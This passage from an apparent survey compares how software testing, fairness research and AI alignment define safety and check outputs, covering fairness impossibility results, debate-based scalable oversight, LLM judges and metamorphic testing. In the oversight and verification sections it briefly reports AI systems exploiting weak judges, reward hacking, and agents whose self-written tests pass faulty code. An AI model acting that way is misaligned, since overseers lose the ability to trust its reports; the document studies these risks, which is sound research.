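Harding and Kirk-Giannini want an even broader use of "AI safety" than the one Khlaaf objects to. They are philosophers and use conceptual engineering, a method of asking what concept would be most useful instead of how people currently use a word. Under their definition, the "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They defend this definition against two narrower ones. The "Catastrophic Conception" restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems, and the "Engineering Conception" restricts it to the methods of safety engineering.

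One argument for the broad definition is that it better explains what the field's research has in common. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and its methods are largely the same whatever the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its pre-training text contained such material, so a definition that included only the instructions would separate two problems with the same cause.

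Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm. They imagine researchers choosing projects, and governments choosing advisers, purely by how much each is likely to reduce harm. Either narrower definition would automatically put some useful projects at a disadvantage. The argument reaches its conclusion a little too easily, because it assumes that people can tell which choices would reduce harm most. Real funders cannot readily compare a study of hiring bias with a study of deception in future models, and a smaller field may develop its methods faster. In response to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on those risks would still come first if it had the most merit, although they suspect that it does not.

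Suppose one researcher retrains the hiring model to follow the employer's unstated wish to treat parents decently, another counts how many parents it excludes, and a third searches for hazards that nobody has considered. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call all three projects AI safety because all three aim to reduce harm. Khlaaf would class the retraining as work on requirements. But they are answering different questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to know which research belongs to a field, whereas Khlaaf wants to know what a developer may claim about a particular system. The retraining could reduce harm a good deal without entitling the employer to call the system safe, because the model might also mark down people with foreign qualifications, and nobody has checked whether it does.

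A reader can easily confuse the two claims when a company that publishes "safety research" also sells the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about such "safety-washing" too, but they blame narrow definitions of safety, which let a company resist regulation of what it does now by talking only about future catastrophes. Their broader definition would not prevent the confusion that concerns Khlaaf.

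They disagree more deeply about AI systems that act on their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to the harms such systems might cause, so a field limited to its methods would neglect them. Khlaaf and Myers West regard many claims about such systems as speculative and want evidence tied to a specific use and a stated limit. That standard is sensible for approving a weapon or a power station, but it would be too strict for choosing research topics, because researchers have to study a poorly understood danger before they can quantify it.

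Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that work on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same venues and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### An early bridge from safety engineering

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) attempted to put fairness and technical reliability under a single definition. It appeared in January 2016, five months before *Concrete Problems* and before most of this argument. It defined safety as reducing the risk and uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Varshney was especially interested in epistemic uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge that they could in principle obtain.

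Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over past examples, which addresses risk but not this uncertainty. The past examples may differ from the cases the model will meet, or include almost none of a certain kind. A low average also provides little assurance if the model will be used on only a handful of patients. And the penalty usually measures how far a prediction is from the truth, regardless of how much a mistake harms the person concerned. Varshney points out that in a loan decision, the usual penalty matches the lender's interests, while the applicant wants approval and society wants protected groups to be treated fairly.

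Varshney took four strategies from safety engineering and looked for equivalents in machine learning. One of these, inherently safe design, removes the hazard, as when airship builders stop using hydrogen. The machine-learning equivalent is to use interpretable models and leave out variables that do not cause the outcome.

A safety reserve is spare capacity, such as building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Write $\theta$ for something unknown about the future, such as what next year's applicants will be like, $R(h,\theta)$ for the risk of model $h$ in that future, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk anybody could have achieved by knowing $\theta$ in advance. A cautious developer chooses the model that makes

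$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

as small as possible. Suppose the best achievable risks are 0.10 if next year's applicants resemble last year's and 0.20 if they do not. A model with risks of 0.10 and 0.40 is perfect in the familiar case but twice as bad as necessary in the other. A model with risks of 0.13 and 0.24 is never more than 1.3 times as bad as necessary, so the cautious developer prefers it.

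Varshney treats fairness as another safety factor. If $R_p$ is the average harm to members of a protected group and $R_u$ the average harm to everybody else, the developer limits the ratio $R_p/R_u$. The paper's formula requires this ratio to be at least 4/5, which seems to be a mistake. American employment guidelines apply the four-fifths minimum to selection rates, where a low ratio means that the protected group is selected less often. Since a low ratio of harm means that the group is harmed less, protecting it requires a maximum, such as 5/4.

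The other two strategies, safe failure and procedural safeguards, are based on the assumption that things will go wrong. A system that fails safely, such as an electrical fuse, remains harmless when it cannot do its job. A model can fail safely by giving no prediction and passing the case to a person. Developers usually have it do this when a case lies close to the boundary between yes and no, but Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means little where the training data are sparse. For example, a ship's purser's application for the payroll job should go to a human reader even if it lies far from the boundary. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core system, such as audits, warnings, open data and software that guides inexperienced users.

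This scheme covers fairness researchers' main concern and several of alignment researchers' concerns. Varshney separates applications with serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis, lending and sentencing, from those where safety matters much less, such as choosing the top news story on a web portal. A threshold like this can overlook harms that are small for each person but large in total, since a badly chosen headline may barely affect one reader but reach millions.

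### From "safety" to "security" in government

Engineers distinguish safety from security, but their definitions differ slightly. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate unintended harm from deliberate attack, using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short value calculated from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum, so protection against attack requires a code that depends on a secret key. By the paper's definitions, a medical AI system that protects its data well but gives biased results is secure but unsafe.

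Governments have renamed their AI institutes for different reasons. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and said it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

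Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) added that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. So despite the word "security", the institute's remit still covered the main worry of alignment researchers, but not that of fairness researchers.

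Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told The Independent that the narrower remit could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and that neglecting bias might turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Khlaaf (2025), by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" and said evaluators must be independent of industry. The government had announced the new name and a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

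Days before the British change, US Vice President JD Vance had said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and would depend on building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would still test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

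Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it more favourably, as the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie is right that the government kept testing for dangerous capabilities, but the list of priorities does not mention bias, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include harms that researchers expect only from future systems.

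In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 the US government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). By November the American centre was apparently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre's independence may matter more than its name. The White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), and the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing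 its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

### Harms outside each definition

Testers can report only failures to meet stated requirements, and nobody stated one about career breaks. If the employer wrote an unjust requirement, a competent tester would confirm that the model met it.

The FAccT papers on fairness usually compare outcomes between groups, a method that does not detect harm that affects everyone equally. For example, a model that misread one CV in ten at random would treat all groups alike, but many people would still miss out on an interview. The method is even less useful for assessing human extinction, which would leave no better-off group for comparison.

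Alignment has the opposite weakness when it aims to protect humanity as a whole, because it can overlook particular people. Wang recalls a question that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, raised around the 2023 British AI safety summit: if an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, is that not existential for her? The partner might be using a model that does exactly what he intends, and that model would be aligned under a definition based on the user's intentions.

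A safety engineer would recognise the threat to the woman as a hazard, but might miss harms that fall below a threshold or are too unfamiliar to assign a probability to. Calling an applicant "less committed" seems trivial in one summary, but the same phrase in thousands of summaries could affect how employers see parents in general.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that even the Safety Conception has limits. Questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about harm, and accountability is mainly a matter of justice for people whom a system has already harmed. For example, if a model takes two seconds to reject a job applicant whom any recruiter would have rejected, she is no worse off, but she may still object that a company can decide about her in this way without giving a reason or letting her appeal. Research on her complaint would fall outside AI safety unless it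 also aimed to reduce harm.

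## Deciding whether an output is wrong

People can agree on what counts as harm and still be unable to recognise it in a particular output. None of the three communities has a reliable set of correct answers to check outputs against, though for different reasons. Software testers usually assume that a right answer exists but takes too much work to find. Fairness researchers disagree about what standard makes an answer right. Alignment researchers are preparing for systems whose work evaluators do not understand well enough to check.

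### The oracle problem

Suppose the employer uses an ordinary program to calculate each employee's net pay. A tester can easily run it on a million invented employees, but checking the results requires knowing what each of them should receive. Whatever determines the correct amount is a test oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues found 694 publications on test oracles from 1978, when the term first appeared, to 2012. Even so, they think researchers had given much less attention to checking outputs than to generating inputs.

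Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects what a program does but may leave some cases undecided. They compare it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For example, a tester might check only that the net pay and deductions on a payslip add up to gross pay. This oracle is complete because it accepts every correct payslip, but unsound because it also accepts many with the wrong tax.

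The most studied kind of test oracle is the specified oracle, a set of rules precise enough for a machine to check, such as a payroll program's tax tables and the formulas for applying them. Specifications are often missing or out of date, so testers also derive oracles from other sources. They may compare a new version of the program with the old one, or with a reference program that another team wrote independently (a pseudo-oracle). They may also use metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs with each other. Testers can use an implicit oracle without knowing anything about payroll, because a crash is nearly always a fault. If none of these is available, a person has to check the output.

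People are slow at judging outputs, so some researchers try to reduce the work involved, which Barr and colleagues call the human oracle cost. They remove redundant tests, shorten the remaining ones and make the inputs look realistic. In one set of case studies, people judged tests faster and more accurately when their text resembled real language instead of random characters. People also make mistakes. When reviewers checked rules that a tool had inferred about some Java programs, they misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

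Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle for programs that people write because they do not already know the answer. Many learned models are programs of this kind. Aleti (2023), in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems*, adds that a system that writes text or makes images may have no single correct output, and that human evaluators often disagree about the quality of an output. Aleti suggests training an oracle to detect bias by learning from human evaluators. The evaluators would then not have to label every test, but the oracle would also learn their idea of bias.

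### What a measurement is supposed to measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, approach the problem through the social sciences, where researchers routinely study constructs, which are things they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status or being a good payroll clerk. To measure a construct, somebody has to choose observable quantities and assume how they relate to it. The employer did this when it used staying for two years as its measure of a good clerk. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the fairness literature come directly from mismatches between constructs and their measurements.

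Their clearest example comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and used predicted future costs as a proxy for need. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black and White patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health. Held-out data would not have revealed the problem, since a model can predict costs accurately and still be wrong about need.

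A measurement should first be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a difference due more to the measurement than to his teaching.

Jacobs and Wallach then divide construct validity into seven aspects, each a matter of degree, which the employer could apply to its two-year measure. Face validity is only about whether the results look plausible. A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant and nothing else, and length of stay doesn't cover whether the clerk gets the sums right. To check convergent validity, the employer could compare its measure with a well-established one, perhaps supervisors' ratings. Discriminant validity is poor if the measure also picks up something different, such as who has small children. Predictive validity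 is about how well the measure predicts related facts outside it, such as how many payslips a clerk later has to correct. Hypothesis validity is similar, but concerns claims of wider interest, such as that good training produces better clerks. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement, including who loses work because of it.

Fairness is a construct too, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, and group fairness requires similar treatment for different groups. A tester who changes only the first name on an application is testing something close to individual fairness, while an auditor who compares interview rates is measuring group fairness. A system can pass one test and fail the other even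 if neither person made a mistake. Jacobs and Wallach think that many apparently mathematical disputes about fairness are really about values, and that the mathematics hides the choice of values from the people it affects.

### Fairness measures that conflict

A small example shows the mathematics behind the best-known dispute. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for the payroll job. Sixty of group A and 40 of group B would stay for two years, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The model picks the people it predicts will stay, and its precision is the share of those picked who would stay. A false negative is someone who would stay but isn't picked, and a false positive is someone who is picked but would leave before two years.

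| | Group A | Group B, same precision | Group B, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay / would leave | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Stayers picked | 48 | 32 | 32 |
| Leavers picked | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Stayers missed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Leavers picked, as a share of all leavers | 30% | 13% | 30% |

If the employer requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of the model's picks stay in each group, a leaver from group A is more than twice as likely to be picked as a leaver from group B. If it requires equal error rates, precision falls to 64% in group B, which gives a recruiter who notices a reason to trust the model's picks from that group less. Retraining cannot fix this, because to pick 18 leavers from group B with a precision of 80%, the model would also have to pick 72 stayers, and the group has only 40.

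Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. Write $p$ for the base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The last factor is the share of stayers the model picks. The middle factor is the number of leavers it picks for each stayer it picks, and the first factor converts the product of the other two into a share of all leavers. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different $p$, their FPRs must differ, unless the model picks no leavers or no stayers.

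Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were right. In the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, a tool that was equally precise for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

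Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required a score of 70%, say, to mean a 70% chance in both groups, and people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. These requirements can all be met only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The result also applies to scores that people assign.

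The conflict is less severe if small differences between groups are acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that many models can nearly satisfy all three measures even when base rates differ moderately. With the COMPAS base rates, a model could have precision of 80% and 75% for the two groups, miss 25% and 20% of reoffenders, and wrongly flag 20% and 17% of people who do not reoffend. No gap exceeds five points, but the example assumes that a model this accurate can be built. With the base rates in the payroll example, the same precision and miss rates would put the false positive rates ten points apart.

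Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who adjust their behaviour to the way a system classifies them, and proves that equal precision and equal error rates can then hold together. The proof shows that suitable rules exist, but an employer might have great difficulty finding one. A base rate may also be a poor measurement, although the equation holds even then. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that this includes false arrests and misses crimes for which nobody was arrested.

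### When the judge knows less than the system

Suppose the employer now asks an AI system to redesign its payroll for nine countries and gets a plan several thousand pages long. The managers cannot tell whether the plan is lawful, but at present they could hire tax lawyers to check it, so their problem is mostly cost. Alignment researchers want methods of checking that would still work if no lawyer understood the plan either, and they call this scalable oversight. They usually test such methods by giving judges questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges do not.

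In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The judge only has to decide which side has argued for the truth, without solving the problem independently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several language models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge first chose a statement and rated their confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements over three rounds, writing at most 100 words each time, without seeing the opponent's argument from the same round. After the debate, the judge chose again.

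Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Accuracy was highest with weighted voting among several people, where it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges were still not very good after a debate, since guessing between two statements would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

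Language-model judges did not benefit consistently. When they started without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority corrected itself. The opposite happened in mixed panels.

In model-assisted critique, a simpler method, one model proposes an answer, another writes a critique agreeing or disagreeing with it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a weaker model judging a stronger one. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with giving the judge only the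 proposer's argument. (The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.) Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

The other two pairs showed no benefit. Their critics were hardly better than the judges at spotting errors, and the judges checked far less after seeing a critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on a critic, though five pairs are too few to support a general rule. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another way to help weak judges, in which the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

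How well all of these methods work depends on the gap in skill between judge and system. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game in a 2025 study that Elasky and colleagues cite. Debate did best for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. Systems trained against a weak judge may also learn to exploit it.

### Evidence that fails together

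Task decomposition divides a hard question into easier ones. People or weaker models check the pieces, and somebody combines the results to answer the original question. For the payroll plan, one lawyer could check the Dutch pensions and another could check the Danish holiday pay. This helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole plan.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a future in which AI systems do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. They doubt that dividing this research into pieces will be enough, because some pieces would still require difficult judgement, such as how far an experiment on a small model applies to a much larger one. Training on human approval could make things worse, because the remaining mistakes would tend to be those that reviewers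 miss.

Combining the findings of several studies is a separate problem. Suppose ten studies each find that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how such systems work, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead can be 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated studies are especially likely to share errors because the systems that write them share weights and training data. Existing methods of decomposition, including debate, do not handle shared errors well.

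Software testers encountered the same difficulty with reference programs. If two teams misread a tax rule in the same way, their payroll programs will agree on the wrong amount. Knight and Leveson showed experimentally that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) applies this finding to AI agents that write both a program and its tests. If an agent misunderstands the specification, its code can be wrong and still pass all its tests.

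Sion and April planted 46 faults in three programs. The agent's own tests caught fewer of them than tests by a verifier without access to the agent's earlier work. A verifier from another company caught no more faults than a verifier from the same company. These results support separating the verifier from the agent's reasoning, but using another company's verifier may add little. The study was small, and because the original programs were correct, it cannot show how often two companies' models would misread the same specification.

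### What each community takes for granted

The definition of ground truth in software testing assumes that a right answer exists. Barr and colleagues allow that correctness may be a subjective human assessment, but the methods they survey mainly reduce the effort each assessment takes. Shorter tests, for example, won't resolve a disagreement between two managers about whether a career break should count against an applicant.

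Fairness researchers would quickly notice that disagreement. However, they can calculate error rates only when someone knows the true outcome, and an employer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have stayed. For a system that gives long, technical advice, an auditor would have to judge every piece of advice before comparing groups. If the auditor cannot tell which advice was wrong, choosing between equal precision and equal error rates is of little use.

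Alignment experiments have the opposite limitation. Carro and colleagues could report accuracy because they had decided in advance which statements were true. Debate might raise considerations about career breaks that the managers had overlooked, but researchers could not measure whether it made the managers' decisions more accurate. Even on factual questions, alignment researchers face the problem of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bowkis and colleagues worry, for example, that tests of honesty are only proxies for whether a powerful system is aligned. A cleverer judge would not solve this problem if the test measured the wrong thing.

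### Language models as judges

When there is no answer key, many researchers now use a language model to judge outputs, mainly because it can evaluate thousands of them overnight. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong models' judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. But the models favoured longer answers and their own answers, and their judgments were affected by the order in which answers appeared.

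A model's agreement with human judges is good evidence that its judgments are correct when the humans know the answer and the model is used only to save money. Agreement is weaker evidence when people disagree about the standard, because a model can score well by siding with the majority. If the work is too hard for the human judges, a model may agree with them because it makes the same mistakes. A high agreement rate alone doesn't show which of these cases applies.

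Research on model judges has nevertheless created some links between the communities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's construct validity framework to examine language models as judges, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the idea to evaluations of AI agents in which several automated stages feed into each other. Construct validity comes from the social sciences, but both papers cite Jacobs and Wallach, who had applied it to fairness, and both use it for problems well beyond discrimination. Sion and April connect software testing and alignment by discussing the oracle problem together with reward hacking.

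So far the communities share the practice of using models as judges more than they share a way of checking those judges. Elasky and colleagues used problems that a computer could mark, so they could measure exactly when a critic helps, but they say the result may not carry over to vaguer tasks. Hiring is one such task. An employer that asked a model to judge its shortlists would still need people to decide what a fair shortlist is, and some cases with known outcomes to test whether the model can recognise one.

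## Testing with pairs of inputs

A tester can see that two scores for job applications contradict each other without knowing the correct score for either. Researchers in all three communities use this. They change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, or no effect, then run the system again and check whether the output matches that expectation. This avoids the oracle problem, because a rule about how two outputs relate is often much easier to find than the correct outputs themselves.

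### A rule that connects two outputs

Suppose a program gives 0.932 as the sine of 1.2. Few people could say whether that is right. But $\sin(\pi-x)=\sin x$ for every $x$, so a tester can run the program on $\pi-1.2$, about 1.942, and expect 0.932 again. If the program returns 0.917, at least one answer is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which.

This rule is a metamorphic relation. Write $f$ for the program, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for two or more inputs, $R_i$ for a relation between the inputs, and $R_o$ for the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The metamorphic relation is the statement

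$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

In the example, $R_i$ is $x_2=\pi-x_1$ and $R_o$ is $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$. $R_o$ can also be an inequality. For example, a tester could check a payroll program with the rule that income tax must not fall if gross pay rises and nothing else changes.

The method comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which objects to setting a test aside once the program has passed it, because a related input may still expose a fault. In one example, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It starts in the middle, at 15, and continues in whichever half must contain the number. A bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the right, but it still finds 25 at position 6. The tester then looks up the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, and the program reports that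 neither is in the list.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, emphasises that the method saves labour. Somebody has to label every example in an ordinary test set, but one relation can check millions of generated inputs. Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

Violating a relation proves a fault only if every correct program would satisfy it. Mathematics guarantees this for the sine function's identities. For a hiring model, people have to decide that an applicant's first name must not affect the result, and the test's validity depends on that decision.

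### Changing only a protected attribute

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues presented in 2017, is built on a single relation: changing a protected attribute, such as race or sex, must not change the decision. Their causal discrimination score is the share of possible inputs that violate it. Write $K$ for the set of all possible inputs, $S(k)$ for the decision on input $k$, and $A$ for the protected attributes. The score is

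$$d_A(S)=\frac{\#\{k\in K:\ S(k)\neq S(k')\ \text{for some}\ k'\in K\ \text{that differs from}\ k\ \text{only in}\ A\}}{\#K}.$$

Themis estimates this from a random sample of inputs, and stops when the margin of error is small enough.

Earlier researchers had mostly compared groups. A group score is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates, so a lender that approves 30% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones has a score of 10%. Galhotra and colleagues show that this score can miss differences in how groups are treated. If a lender approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group who have the most savings, the approval rates are equal and the score is zero, even though the lender treats the two groups differently.

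Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems on census and credit data, including 12 versions whose designers had tried to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree meant to treat the sexes equally, had a group score for sex of only 0.52%, but its causal score was 11.27%, meaning that changing the applicant's sex changed the result for 11.27% of inputs. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race, which that version was not designed to protect. The researchers prove that a group score can never exceed the causal score. In several rows of their results it does, by up to 1.7 points, so the measurements contain some error, but far too little to explain the gap of more than ten points between the tree's two scores for sex.

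The relation resembles individual fairness, which in its usual mathematical form requires the distance between the outputs for two people to be no greater than the distance between the people:

$$D\big(f(x),f(y)\big)\le d(x,y).$$

Themis covers the special case in which $d$ is zero because the two people differ only in a protected attribute. Galhotra and colleagues consider this an advantage because no expert has to define $d$ for everybody else. But the test cannot detect unequal treatment of two applicants with nearly but not exactly the same qualifications.

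Counterfactual fairness is more demanding than a pair test. It compares the decision about an applicant with the decision the same person would have received if they had belonged to another group, allowing for everything else that would then have been different. For example, an applicant might be a woman who spent four years at home with her children. A pair test changes "female" to "male" and leaves the career break in place, so a model that penalises career breaks passes. The model might fail under counterfactual fairness, because as a man she might never have taken the break. Applying this definition requires a theory of how sex affects careers, and people may disagree about that theory. Galhotra and colleagues add that the definition compares probabilities, so it can miss favouritism towards some members of a group when the system treats other, similar members badly.

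The idea also came from outside software testing. *Fairway* (2020), which describes a later tool for building fair software, bases its test on situation testing, in which investigators send out matched applicants who differ in one protected attribute.

### From 500 pairs to 54 faults

Suppose the supplier adjusts the payroll model, and the employer wants to know whether an applicant's name still affects the score. A tester takes 500 applications and copies each one, replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha".

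The tester first has to allow for randomness. If repeated scores for the same application have a standard deviation of four points, as Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues found for one recent model, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2}$, or 5.7 points. Nearly every pair would then break a rule that the scores must be equal. The tester therefore scores each version eight times and compares the averages, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to two points. With a tolerance of five points, only about six of the 500 pairs should break the rule by chance.

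| Step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in first name | 500 |
| Average scores differ by more than five points | 88 |
| Difference disappears when the tester scores the pair again | 10 |
| New name clashes with something else in the application | 24 |
| Confirmed faults | 54 |

In most of the 24 clashes, the applicant's name was changed to "Lakisha" but the reference letter is still about "Emily". The model may have lowered the score because the documents did not match, which would be reasonable. That leaves 54 faults, or 61% of the violations.

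"Emily" scores higher in 30 of the 54 pairs and "Lakisha" in 24, so the average gap over all the applications is close to zero, and an auditor who looked only at averages would find almost nothing. If the model instead took two points off every "Lakisha" application, only about 33 pairs would break the five-point rule, but the penalty would show clearly in the average over 500 pairs. A careful tester would therefore look at both the average gap and the number of pairs that break the rule.

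Themis counts changed decisions instead of changed scores. If only one of the two versions reaches the shortlist in 15 of the 54 pairs, the causal discrimination score is 15 out of 500, or 3%.

### Checking the violations by hand

The number of studies that apply metamorphic testing to language models has grown quickly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two, some of which use language models to invent the metamorphic relations. Few researchers have examined whether the violations these tests find are real faults.

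Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested language models with pairs of inputs on a large scale in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers, leaving out papers that tested only for bias, and programmed 36 of them. Under one relation, paraphrasing a text must not change which conclusions follow from it. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models, in four tasks such as answering questions and judging the tone of a film review. On average, the models violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests, although the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

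Cho and colleagues then checked a sample of violations by hand (the paper gives its size as both 937 and 967) and judged 62% to be true positives, meaning real faults. The paper's introduction mislabels this figure "FP" (false positives), but the detailed results and Terragni's later article show that it means true positives. They took three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, however common each kind was, so the 62% is an average over kinds of test. The share among all violations could be quite different.

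The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. A program meant to add a harmless spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which could confuse a human reader too. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The program sometimes treated "unknown" and a phrase with the same meaning as different answers. It also rejected "successor" because the first answer had been "son", although both described how Charles II was related to Charles I. Despite some randomness, most failures recurred when Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests, with 62% failing in at least six of ten runs.

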